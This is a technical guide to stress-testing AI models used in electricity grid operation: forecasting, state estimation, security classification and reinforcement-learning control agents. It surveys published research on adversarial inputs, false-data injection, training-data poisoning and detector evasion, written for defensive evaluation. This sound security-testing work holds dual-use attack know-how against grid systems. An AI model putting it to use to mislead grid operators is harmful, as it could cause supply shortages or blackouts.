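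The operator could run short in at least two ways. In the first, the forecast is 700 MW too low (assumed probability 1 in 200) and the 900 MW generator fails in the same hour (1 in 1,000). If these events are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 200,000. In the second, the forecast alone is 1,600 MW too low (1 in 1 million). The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to about −12.2 for the first path and −13.8 for the second, so the search would rank the combined failure higher.

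Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They compared the method with random sampling on 100 simulated encounters. The search found more near-collisions as its computing time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the computing times they tried. Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the two aircraft were turning towards each other, and one had made two vertical manoeuvres before it received any advice.

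The search program only had to control the simulator's random numbers and read the outcome, so it worked without access to the internals of ACAS X, which the team received as finished software. A grid operator could therefore use this method even if its vendor will not disclose its model. The team also ran two systems side by side to look for cases in which only one failed. An operator could do the same to find conditions in which a newly retrained forecast causes a shortage but the previous version would not.

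In *Predicting Failures in Power Grids*, Chertkov, Pan and Stepanov (2010) searched for the most probable pattern of demand that would force an operator to disconnect customers, using a model of Guam's grid and a standard test system. They found that if the grid was healthy in normal operation, the most likely failures involved unusual demand at only a few locations. This suggests that testers need not disturb every input at once to find a weakness.

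Other grid studies search for damaging scenarios rather than likely ones. In *Discovering the Most Severe K-Point Failure Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Sahu and colleagues (2026) look for the worst failure involving a given number of points. *Discovery of False Data Injection Attacks on Power Grid Frequency Controllers* (2023) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent learned how best to feed false data to controllers that help keep frequency stable. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), researchers trained an adversary against a grid-control agent and then used it to make the agent more robust.

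Searching for damaging inputs is the better approach to the manipulation layer, because a search that penalises unusual inputs may miss the change an attacker would choose. Testers can assign probabilities to the weather and equipment failures but let the search use any manipulation within the threat model without penalty.

If adaptive stress testing finds no failures, that does not prove there are none, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Formal verification can sometimes prove that there are none by checking every possible case in a mathematical model, but it struggles with large systems. Adaptive stress testing also does not estimate how often a system fails. Lipkis and Agogino of NASA point out that it tends to return many slight variations of one failure, and that the tiny probability of each can make a system look much safer than it is.

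Their remedy is to sample around the failures the search found and then reweight the results. If testers make a cold spell 50 times as common in the test as in reality, each failure during a cold spell counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives guarantees for such weighted estimates from a limited number of runs. Lipkis and Agogino found that these estimates tend to be too low, because the sampling can concentrate on one type of failure and miss others. They suggest an ordinary random sample as a separate check, even if it produces no failures.

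### How much a clean test proves

A random sample without failures still sets an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of scenarios, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers find the 95% upper bound by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

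After 300 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs may be too high. If each run represents one hour of operation, that rate allows almost one failure a year. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure would cause, and the operator sets it in its pass marks.

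The rule also requires independent runs, which weather makes difficult because one hot afternoon tends to follow another. If an operator replays 300 consecutive hours (less than two weeks) without a failure, but the period contains only 12 independent days of weather, the upper bound is about 22%, not 1%. Drawing hours at random from many years would bring the runs much closer to independence.

The time each run takes often limits how many are possible. At one second each, 30,000 runs take a little over eight hours, but at five minutes each they take 104 days. Running 300 of the five-minute runs would take 25 hours. Testers may have to run the large sample on a fast simulator, then rerun the worst cases on a detailed one.

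The 3/*n* bound applies only to scenarios drawn at random with the same probabilities as in the test, so it does not cover an attacker, who chooses scenarios deliberately. If one in a million permitted changes to the weather feed causes a shortage, a random test of 30,000 changes has a 97% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who has found one such change can use it every time, so the failure rate under attack could be 100%.

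Drawing operating conditions and contingencies at random, then searching for the most damaging manipulation in each, is more efficient than adding more random runs. If the search fails to cause a shortage in any of 300 cases, testers can be about 95% confident that it would succeed in fewer than 1% of such conditions. This bound applies only to the search method used, and a better one might succeed more often.

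An attacker can also wait for the right conditions. If 1% of hours are vulnerable, an attacker with ten days of access, as in the operator's threat statement, can expect two or three vulnerable hours. Testers should report which hours are vulnerable as well as how many, so that the operator can hold more reserve or ignore the suspect feed at those times.

### Plausibility

Developers may dismiss a failure by calling the scenario unrealistic, and sometimes they are right. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to swerve violently towards another aircraft. Their simulator left out the early warnings that would make such a swerve even less likely in real life. Testing therefore includes checking whether anything the simulator leaves out would change how likely a failure is.

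A scenario has to obey the laws of physics and stay within the threat model, but it does not have to resemble a past event. Testers can check whether the probabilities assumed for operating conditions and contingencies make sense, especially for events that occur together. In the earlier example, multiplying 1 in 200 by 1 in 1,000 gave 1 in 200,000. If severe cold makes both a large forecast error and a generator failure more likely, the true probability could be many times higher. Chertkov and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own model, which ignored that customers in the same weather tend to change their demand together.

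Results can also be sensitive to less obvious assumptions. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults on a 118-bus test grid with and without random fluctuations near the faulted line. More of the monitored lines appeared to be at risk with the fluctuations, but the study could not establish which version was closer to reality. Testers facing this kind of uncertainty can run both versions and look more closely at a failure in either.

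### Coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions tested, and the number of runs is a poor measure of it. Suppose the operator divides its scenarios into six kinds of weather, four levels of demand, three contingencies and four manipulations, which makes 288 combinations. If all are equally likely, 300 random runs will still leave about 100 untested. Reaching the 1% bound for each combination separately would take 86,400 clean runs, 300 for each.

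The operator can begin with one run of every combination, then use its remaining runs on the combinations where the reserve came closest to running out. A chart of the combinations also shows managers which ones they have not tested. It can't show a category that nobody thought to include, such as an altered demand meter, so the test may be incomplete even when the chart is full.

Crashed simulations can leave gaps that are harder to notice. Tackett and colleagues discarded runs in which the simulator stopped after load shedding or produced less than 50 seconds of data afterwards. This was sensible, since they could not tell whether the grid had recovered. They kept about 12,800 runs and reported a decent sample of every category of attack. But simulators often have trouble when conditions change violently, so the discarded runs may include some of the most dangerous cases. Testers should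 count these runs as unresolved and repeat them with another simulator where they can.

### Overfitting to published scenarios

Published scenarios let operators compare products on equal terms, but they also let vendors train their models on the benchmark events or keep adjusting the models until they pass. A model tuned to a benchmark cold event then does well in the test without becoming any safer in a different cold spell. NERC's plan to keep every benchmark event in a shared library makes sense for planners because they are studying a physical grid, which can't learn the events as a forecasting model can.

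Testers can keep some scenarios private and compare a model's results on them with its results on the published ones. If a model passes 98 of 100 published scenarios but only 85 of 100 equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the published set. Testers can also vary the published scenarios, for example by moving a storm six hours later or removing a different generator. A model that passes the original scenario but fails a slightly milder version is especially suspect.

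Once testers describe a failure so that the developer can fix it, that scenario is no longer private. Rerunning it shows whether the repair worked, but the rerun does not count towards the 3/*n* bound. If one of the operator's 300 runs fails and the developer changes the model, the operator needs 300 new runs to support the 1% claim again.

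## Testing models that forecast, estimate and classify

After running a stress scenario, testers have to judge how bad the model's output is. For forecasts, state estimates and security labels, they need both the error on unaltered data and the largest error an attacker could cause within the threat model.

### Clean error and worst-case error

Call the model *f*, its inputs *x* and the correct answer *y*. The clean error is |*f*(*x*) − *y*|, the error when nobody has altered the inputs. For the worst-case error, testers add a change *δ* to the inputs and look for the permitted change that does the most damage:

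worst-case error = max |*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *y*|, where |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*ᵢ for every input *i*, and *x* + *δ* is physically possible

The limit *ε*ᵢ comes from the threat model. It might be 3 °C for a weather feed the attacker controls and zero for a meter the attacker cannot reach.

Suppose the invented operator's demand is 20,000 MW and its forecast is 19,700 MW, an error of 300 MW before any attack. If the two weather feeds agree, an attacker can lower one by 3 °C, which lowers the forecast by 150 MW and raises the worst-case error to 450 MW. But if the original forecast had been 300 MW too high, the same attack would have reduced the error to 150 MW. Testers should therefore report how far the forecast moved as well as its final error. For this reason, the electricity price study *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) compares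 attacked forecasts with forecasts from unaltered data.

The same study replaced negative values for load, wind and solar power with zero, because negative values are physically impossible and trivial to detect. Larger changes were also easier to detect. Similar limits apply to other inputs. Solar output cannot rise at midnight, and power flow readings must agree with one another.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) drops the fixed limit on the size of the attacker's changes and allows any change that does not raise more alarms than normal data would. This is closer to what a real attacker faces, but the result depends on the alarm, so testers have to repeat the test whenever the operator adjusts the alarm.

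Testers can rarely find the exact maximum change in a large neural network's output. A search gives the largest change it found, so the true maximum is at least that large. A mathematical proof can rule out changes above a certain size, but this upper bound is often too pessimistic. If a search finds a 160 MW drop in the forecast and a proof rules out drops above 230 MW, testers still don't know whether the model meets the operator's 200 MW limit.

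### Load and renewable forecasts

Anand and Pappas tested a neural network that forecasts one large customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84 hours. Its average percentage error on clean data was 6.53%. The simulated attacker knew the model and the alarm and could alter the recent consumption readings.

The researchers tried two alarms, each with a model they had already trained to resist attacks. The first compared new readings with earlier forecasts. The second used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal data and does badly on unusual data. Under attack, the average error rose from 46 kW to 108 kW with the first alarm and to 225 kW with the second.

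Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because the attacker caused less error against it per unit of change to the inputs. That is a poor measure for an operator, who has to cover the error however much the inputs were changed. The autoencoder let through changes more than twice as large as the alternative did, even though it gave more false alarms (four or five a month, compared with two or three a year).

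An attacker without access to the model could also do damage. Anand and Pappas estimated the model's behaviour from data alone, and the resulting attacks caused at least 33% more error than a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals to work out which input changes matter most. However, the gradient-based attack was a weak comparison because it used a small step size, and the data-only attacker was given the customer's true future consumption, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

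The same paper shows why testers should include the longest forecasts. In a simplified linear version of the model, the possible error can grow exponentially with the forecast horizon if the model feeds its own predictions back in an unstable way. It can also grow with the length of the history the model reads. In a small experiment on an artificial signal, the error rose in both cases.

Forecast errors matter because operators base decisions on forecasts. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an operator reconnecting customers after a blackout. An attacker can query the load forecasting model, which may run on a cloud service, but does not know its algorithm or parameters. By changing some external inputs to the model, the attacker can cause the operator to choose a plan that fails under the actual load. For example, if the forecast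 is too low, the operator may reconnect more customers than the available generation can supply. Testers can check for this by running each plan against the actual load.

Renewable forecasts need the same tests in the opposite direction, because a wind forecast that is too high leaves the operator short of power. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) tested one network that forecasts individual wind farms and another that covers all of Germany. It distinguished attacks that push the forecast towards a chosen result from attacks that only make it wrong, and proposed a robustness score for the first kind. An operator should also test its load and wind forecasts together, since one weather feed may supply both. If the load forecast is 400 MW too low and the wind forecast is 300 MW too high, the operator is 700 MW short.

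Poisoning tests alter the historical data used to train a forecasting model. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a simple version in which testers raise or lower a random share of past load values by a set percentage before training. Raising the values tends to cause overestimates and economic losses, while lowering them causes underestimates and increases the risk of supply cuts.

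The effect is easy to estimate for a model that follows the average of its training data. If an attacker lowers 20% of past values by 30%, the average falls by 6%, which would take about 1,200 MW off the forecast at the invented operator's peak. The operator excludes this attack from its threat statement because it assumes nobody can alter the demand meters, so it needs good evidence for that assumption.

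### State estimation and false measurements

The state estimator's residual check raises an alarm if the measurements are too far from the readings expected from the estimated state of the grid:

‖*z* − *h*(*x̂*)‖ > *τ*

As before, *z* stands for the measurements and *h*(*x̂*) for the expected readings. The double bars combine the differences between them into one number, and *τ* is the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1% of normal snapshots and the estimator runs once a minute, staff will see about 14 false alarms a day.

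The check measures whether the readings agree with each other and with the network model, not whether they are true. In the earlier substation example, changing only one outgoing reading left 30 MW unaccounted for. But the 300 MW flowing in could also leave as 150 MW on each of the two outgoing lines. If all the readings matched that state while the true flows were different, the estimator would fit them well and report the wrong flows without raising an alarm.

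In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) found that errors that fitted the grid equations changed the residual on a 14-bus test grid by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. However, they used a linear approximation of the power flow equations, and a real estimator normally uses the full nonlinear ones. Errors designed for the approximation generally do not fit the full equations exactly, so the residual check may catch them. A test that uses the approximation can therefore overstate an attacker's chances of avoiding detection. The attacker also needs detailed, current knowledge of the network, which Hoque and colleagues say is difficult to acquire.

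Researchers have trained machine-learning detectors to find false measurements that pass the residual check. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) tested several on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, then averages the result over the classes. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing between two equally common classes gives about 0.5.

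The ordinary residual check flagged every snapshot altered by an attack that ignored the physics of the grid, and every snapshot with random noise of the same size. This agrees with the comparison Zografopoulos and colleagues made between images and grid data. When the altered snapshots were consistent with the physics, the check flagged them no more often than normal data.

Changes that respected the physics still greatly reduced the detectors' scores. An attacker with full knowledge of a neural network changed each estimated voltage or angle by at most 0.1 standard deviations. This cut the network's score from at least 0.988 to 0.30 on both grids. A model that labelled every snapshot an attack would have scored 0.33. Random but physically consistent changes of the same size also lowered scores, to between 0.37 and 0.59 for this network and a quantum model. Islam and Shihavuddin needed this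 random test to tell how much of the loss came from the attacker's skill.

Attackers were less successful when they had to develop their attacks on a substitute model. With the 0.1 limit, attacks that respected the physics and were developed on a substitute neural network did a fifth to a third as much damage to tree-based detectors as attacks that ignored the physics. But on the 118-bus grid, an attack developed on one tree-based model still worked on others. Testers therefore need to try more than one kind of substitute.

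A test of a false-data detector should keep the residual check running and include normal data, random noise, data altered without regard to grid physics, and data altered to stay consistent with it.

A single score does not show how staff would experience an attack. Islam and Shihavuddin set several detectors to give false alarms on about 1% of normal data and attacked them all in the same way. Three detectors then flagged 92% to 94% of normal data, while a fourth caught only 1% of the attacks. Staff would probably notice a flood of false alarms quickly, though they might respond by switching the detector off. They might not notice that a detector was missing attacks. This attack ignored the grid's physics, so checking whether the data was physically consistent could have caught it.

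Checking estimates over time can find some errors that a single snapshot cannot. Hoque and colleagues compared two such methods on 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The first predicts the next estimated state and raises an alarm when the new estimate is too far from the prediction. It can miss slow drift because its predictions drift too. The second learns which combinations of voltages and angles occur in normal operation and looks for unusual ones, however slowly they develop.

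On the 118-bus grid, the method that looks for unusual combinations caught every simulated attack that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48%, while the method based on predictions caught 14%. A test that used only sudden changes would have shown a smaller difference between the two. Testers should lower the rate of change until detection fails and report the rate at which it fails.

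A detector cannot find some errors because its inputs lack the necessary information. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on real traffic in a protocol that carries measurements and commands between control centres and substations. The detector's inputs included which devices communicated and how often, but not the values they sent. It found 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values. Adding the measurements to the inputs might solve this problem, but a better model with the same inputs would not.

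### Classifiers that label the grid secure

Security classifiers predict whether the grid would remain stable and within limits after a disturbance. Like other AI screening tools, they are attractive because they are fast. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) gives the example of voltage stability, where detailed simulation is too slow for real-time use.

Accuracy is especially misleading for these models because dangerous cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 scenarios are dangerous, a classifier that labels everything secure is 99% accurate. Testers should report the number of dangerous cases labeled secure separately from the number of safe cases labeled insecure, because missing a danger can leave the operator unprepared for a failure, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

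*QSTAformer* (2025) tests a voltage stability classifier against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and another with limited knowledge. The attacker alters voltage readings by up to 1%, 3% or 5% of the normal voltage, which the study describes as within the instruments' typical error range. On a 400 kV line, 5% is 20 kV, so an operator should compare these limits with the accuracy of its own instruments. The study reports accuracy before and after each attack under identical training settings, so that differences in training do not affect the comparison.

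Changing a measurement does not change the grid, so the correct label stays the same. A real change in demand can make the grid insecure, so testers who simulate one have to rerun the full calculation to find the correct label. If they keep the old label, they may count a correct warning as a mistake.

Testers should also run the conventional calculation on the altered data, because an error is the classifier's fault only if the conventional calculation gets the same case right. For example, a line with a limit of 500 MW might have to carry 510 MW after another line is lost. If false readings lower the predicted load by 2%, to 499.8 MW, even an exact calculation will wrongly show that the grid is secure.

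### Proving a bound

Formal verification calculates how bad a neural network's output can be for any input in a specified range. This makes it stronger evidence than a search that found no failures, as long as the range includes every input an attacker could produce.

The method is easiest to explain for networks in which each unit is either on, and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or off, and outputs zero because that sum isn't positive. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula whose largest output is easy to find. Mixed-integer linear programming represents each unit's status as 1 or 0 and finds the largest output over all possible patterns.

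Suppose a tiny network adds this amount to a load forecast:

100 × max(0, *δ*) + 100 × max(0, −*δ*) MW

Here *δ* is a temperature error between −1 °C and 1 °C. Each term can reach 100 MW, so a quick calculation that treats them separately gives a bound of 200 MW. But *δ* cannot be positive and negative at once, so the true maximum is 100 MW. If the limit is 150 MW, the quick calculation cannot show whether the network is safe, but the exact method proves that it is.

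The exact method becomes difficult as networks grow, because even fifty units have more than 10¹⁵ possible on-off patterns. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the computation can still become impractical.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems, and demonstrated it on 9-bus, 14-bus and 162-bus grids. Their networks classified whether the grid met the N-1 rule and whether small disturbances would die out. The method could identify ranges of inputs that a network labelled safe or unsafe, and find small input changes that flipped the label.

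Later work extended the method to neural networks that choose generator outputs. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) converts power system problems into a form that general-purpose verification software can handle, which gives grid researchers access to fast tools from other fields. The conversion takes some work because these problems often involve many safety limits and physical equations at once.

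*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) states that exact methods are still typically limited to moderately sized networks with linear constraints, and are too slow to run repeatedly during training. The study instead builds worst-case bounds into training, so that the network learns to keep its largest violation small. Penalising violations in the training data gives no guarantee about the worst case, which may lie between the examples.

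The invented operator's 3 °C check is a linear constraint, so testers could include it when verifying a small forecasting network. The full power flow equations are nonlinear and much harder to include. If testers leave them out, the proof must also cover combinations of measurements that could never occur on the grid, so a safe model may fail verification.

To prove that a model's output is correct, and not just within a certain range, testers need a description of the correct answer for every input. *Closing the Loop* (2022) used a detailed model of a proposed North Sea wind power hub to train a neural network, but found the hub model too complex for worst-case guarantees over the whole range of inputs. Testers could still prove that the network's output changes little around a chosen operating point, then check that point with a full simulation.

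*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses this local approach to measure robustness. The larger the safe range around a case, the more robust the answer. The paper also describes randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the results to choose the label. Smoothing works with any classifier and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. However, it takes longer, and speed is the main reason to use a security classifier. If one answer takes a millisecond, 1,000 copies take a second unless they run in parallel.

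Retraining also adds work, because a proof applies to only one set of model parameters. A forecasting model that is retrained every night needs a new proof each time. The operator could keep using the previous version until the proof for the new one is complete.

### Defences and what they cost

In adversarial training, a model learns from altered inputs paired with the correct answers so that it can resist similar attacks. This can reduce accuracy on normal data, but does not always do so. In Anand and Pappas's test on electricity consumption, the error on normal data fell slightly, from 48.2 kW to 46.4 kW, which they attribute to less overfitting. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, adversarial training significantly improved robustness.

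A lower error under attack does not necessarily mean that a model has become harder to manipulate. Anand and Pappas also tested their method on river flow data:

| Model | Clean error | Error under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 10.62 | 12.06 | 1.44 |
| After adversarial training | 7.35 | 10.10 | 2.75 |

The forecast's error under attack fell by 16%, but the increase in error caused by the attack nearly doubled. The training had made the forecast more accurate in general without making it less sensitive to manipulation. Users may still prefer the new model, but the result is poor evidence that the training protects against attacks.

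Islam and Shihavuddin found that one form of adversarial training raised a quantum classifier's score under attack by 0.344. But in 8 of 10 training runs, the classifier scored little better on unaltered data than a model that always gives the same answer. The same thing happened to a neural network in all 10 runs. A model that always gives the same answer is hard to fool because it ignores its inputs, which also makes it useless. None of the defences they tested made a model robust.

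An ensemble combines several models so that an attacker has to fool more than one. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) describes a pool of neural networks trained on different datasets and updated regularly. On simulated test grids, the pool detected adversarial false-data attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. The operator has to pay for the computing needed to train and update all the models. Ensembles also help less when the models make the same mistakes, so testers should attack the whole pool as well as each model.

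The operator can also change the grid itself by adjusting the reactance of transmission lines that have devices for this. Reactance affects how power divides among the lines. After an adjustment, false measurements that matched the old grid no longer match, so the residual check is more likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues found that this method, used alone, needed large and costly adjustments to work against adversarial attacks. Combined with the pool of models, it needed only moderate adjustments and raised accuracy above 99%.

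These adjustments move power away from its cheapest routes, so the operator pays slightly more to run the grid even when nobody is attacking it. The detectors also need retraining after each change. Chen and colleagues treat the devices' cost as negligible because they assume the devices are already installed. An operator without them would have to include the purchase price.

Tests of a changing defence should give the attacker time to learn about the changes. If an operator adjusts its lines once a day, testers should try one attack that uses yesterday's settings and another that uses today's. The difference in the attacks' success shows how much protection comes from keeping the current settings secret.

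### How evaluation choices decide a result

Islam and Shihavuddin tested whether quantum machine learning, which uses quantum circuits as part of a model, resists attacks better than ordinary machine learning, as some researchers have suggested it could. They compared two quantum models, simulated on ordinary computers, with six classical ones, mainly on data from a laboratory power system at Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Neither quantum model was more accurate or consistently more robust, and the models' ranking depended heavily on how they ran the tests.

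The largest problem for accuracy was data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training. The dataset has 78,368 usable rows in 15 files, and neighbouring rows are often nearly identical. When the researchers split the rows at random, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, and the best detector scored 0.905. When they kept whole files out of training, the same detector scored 0.594, not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

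Leakage also affected which model looked best. Three newer types of model scored between 0.63 and 0.77 with the random split, well below the best detector. With whole files held out, all four scored about 0.59 or 0.60. An operator choosing a product from the random-split results would mostly have been selecting for the ability to memorise near-copies.

Islam and Shihavuddin identified six other choices that changed a result. All the sizes of change below are in standard deviations of the training data:

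| Choice | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| How well the attacker's substitute model fits the data | Attacks from a classical network hurt a quantum model 4.6 times as much as the reverse | With a better fit, 0.9 times as much |
| Whether the attack targets the model directly | A quantum model scores 0.52 under an attack built on another model | It scores 0.01 under its own attack |
| What the attack tries to achieve | The quantum model scores 0.01 when the attack seeks wrong labels | It scores at least 0.44 when the attack moves data away from the model's reference examples |
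| Which size of change the tester reports | A classical model keeps 69% of its score at a limit of 0.5 | It keeps 24% at a limit of 0.1 |
| Where a black-box search starts | The search estimates that a change of 0.57 is enough to fool the quantum model | Another run estimates 4.99 |
| Whether the tester also tries random noise | The search puts 22 to 27 of 28 cases beyond a change of 0.5 | Random noise of 0.5 changes the label in all 28 |

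Several of these attacks were poor enough to make a weak model look strong. In the last row, random noise succeeded where a sophisticated search had failed. A tester who reports that an attack failed should therefore show that the same attack works on a model with a known weakness, and should repeat any random search from several starting points.

The attack did more damage to the classical model in the table at the smaller limit than at the larger one. At the larger limit, the model gave almost everything the same label, which scored better than the confident wrong labels it gave at the smaller limit. An attacker with a larger limit can still make smaller changes, so testers should try several sizes within the limit and report the worst result.

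The size of these effects depends on the data. On the simulated grids, keeping whole days out of training lowered the score by only 0.009 and 0.026, because the data contained no near-copies. Hoque and colleagues found a moderate effect on another dataset, where their detector scored 0.96 when they shuffled the data and 0.88 when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data. An operator therefore has to ask how the vendor split the data or repeat the test itself, because no standard deduction would correct every vendor's score.

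Leakage also makes it look as if there is more evidence than there is. Islam and Shihavuddin's main dataset has 78,368 rows, but they treat it as 15 separate recordings when they draw conclusions about new files. The invented operator should likewise keep whole days or weather events out of training, and leave a gap between the training and test periods if the forecast uses recent demand.

Data preparation can also hide useful information. Islam and Shihavuddin repeated some tests on data from a laboratory gas pipeline, where attackers had injected pressure values as large as 3.4 × 10³⁸. The usual scaling method gave every normal pressure reading the same value, so the models could not tell them apart. After the researchers changed the scaling and retuned the models, six of eight detectors gained 0.17 to 0.20 in macro-F1.

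## Testing reinforcement-learning agents that propose grid actions

Unlike a forecasting model, a reinforcement-learning agent proposes actions, usually to relieve an overloaded line. Each action changes the grid on which the agent makes its next decision, so testers run it in a simulated grid for days of simulated time and judge the whole run.

### How an agent learns and how competitions score it

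Suppose a line rated at 500 MW is carrying 540 MW. An agent could relieve it by switching at a substation or by redispatch, which lowers the output of one power plant and raises that of another. During training, the agent receives the state of a simulated grid, tries an action and gets a reward calculated from the result. Over many runs, it learns which actions lead to a high total reward. Because the agent makes mistakes as it learns, this training can't happen on a real grid, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out.

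RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions to encourage research on reinforcement-learning agents that propose grid actions. Entrants write programs that control a grid in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. The grid in the 2019 competition had 20 lines and 5 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The 2026 grid had 186 lines and 62 generators.

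Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe the rules of the 2026 challenge. Each episode covers one week in five-minute steps, or 2,016 decisions. A line disconnects if it is overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or at once if its current exceeds twice the limit. The episode ends early if the simulator can't find a workable state for the grid or if the generators can't make the changes the agent requests. The score is:

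0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

Both parts of the total score run from −100 to 100. The operation score falls as costs rise, including the cost of a blackout. It is 0 for an agent that does nothing and −100 for one that fails immediately. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. An agent that scores 60 for operation and 90 for low-carbon gets the same total as one that scores 75 and 30, so testers should report the two parts separately.

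They should also report how many episodes the agent completed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a program that completed 184 of 208 episodes in the validation phase and scored 72.93. In the final test it completed 189, but its score fell to 64.39. The team has not isolated the cause.

That program ranked among the top five without a learned decision rule. It generates possible actions by optimisation and compares them in short simulations. An earlier version with a learned policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. This result applies only to the models the team tried, but it is a good reason to compare any learned agent with simpler programs. An agent that did nothing completed 152 of the team's 764 local test episodes, so a useful agent needs to complete many more.

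### Why testers score whole episodes

Testers can check a forecast against the demand that later occurred. Historical records are much less useful for testing an agent, because they show what happened after the operator's actions and not what would have happened after the agent's.

Small error rates also add up over an episode. If an agent makes a good choice in 99.9% of steps and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through a week of 2,016 steps without a bad choice is 0.999²⁰¹⁶, or about 13%. Most bad choices may be harmless, but the agent can't always reverse one quickly. In the 2026 challenge, it has to wait three steps before it can change the same line or substation again. In a simulation in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, the loss of one critical line affected several others after six steps and soon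 led to a blackout, which a test that stopped after the first step would have missed.

Total reward can be misleading as well. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested two attacks on an agent that controls voltage. One reduced the average reward more, but the other caused substantially more voltage violations. Testers who looked only at reward would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. Testers should also count violations, measure how long each lasts and record why each failed episode ended.

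### Robustness and resilience

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to Bessa (2026) in *AINETUS*, its partners include RTE and TenneT, and it runs until March 2027. The EU's list of the project's results (CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*) includes a protocol for evaluating robustness and safety, and a 2025 conference paper by Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos on how to define robustness and resilience for agents that relieve overloaded lines.

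Robustness is how well an agent keeps performing under a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers after its performance has dropped. A simple measure of robustness is the share of reward lost:

(*R* − *R*′) / *R*

Here *R* is the total reward (assumed to be positive) in an undisturbed episode, and *R*′ is the total reward in the same episode with the disturbance. Testers can also count how often the disturbance changes the agent's action. To measure resilience, they can time how long the agent takes to return to its undisturbed performance. They need to compare each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same scenario, because line loading may also fall when demand drops in the evening.

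Suppose two agents normally keep the most heavily loaded line at 85% of its limit, and both receive false readings for an hour. With the first agent, the loading rises to 92% and stays there all afternoon. With the second, it rises to 104% but returns to 85% within 20 minutes after the false readings stop. The first agent is more robust, and the second is more resilient. Under the competition's rules, the first is safer because the second could overload the line for long enough to disconnect it. Recovery time is therefore useful only alongside the size and duration of the worst overload.

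### Opponents that disconnect lines

In many L2RPN environments, a program called the opponent disconnects lines during the episode. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* describes an opponent that has a limited budget and can make only legal attacks, and relates these attacks to the N-1 rule. An N-1 study usually checks one grid condition at a time, while an opponent also tests whether the agent can keep the grid running for days after an outage.

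The 2026 opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions. In each region, it waits an average of 30 hours between attacks, and an attack lasts two hours on average. Within a region, it is four times as likely to attack the most heavily loaded of these lines as the least loaded. These attacks are harder for the agent to handle than attacks on lines chosen at random, but the opponent doesn't learn from the agent's behaviour.

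The program by Krame Kadurha and colleagues avoids most of the attacks by keeping one attackable line disconnected in each region when loading permits. Under the challenge's rules, the opponent cancels an attack if any such line in the region is already out of service. Over 764 local episodes, the program faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the team turned off the deliberate disconnections.

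| Version of the program | Attacks | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects lines to prevent attacks | 62 | 706 of 764 |
| Does not disconnect them | 2,378 | 679 of 764 |

The team says that the number of attacks measures the program's exposure to them, not how well it withstands them. The second row is more informative for a grid operator, because a real attacker would not stop when one line was out of service and might exploit the weakened grid. Testers should report how many attacks took place and repeat the test with an opponent that follows different rules.

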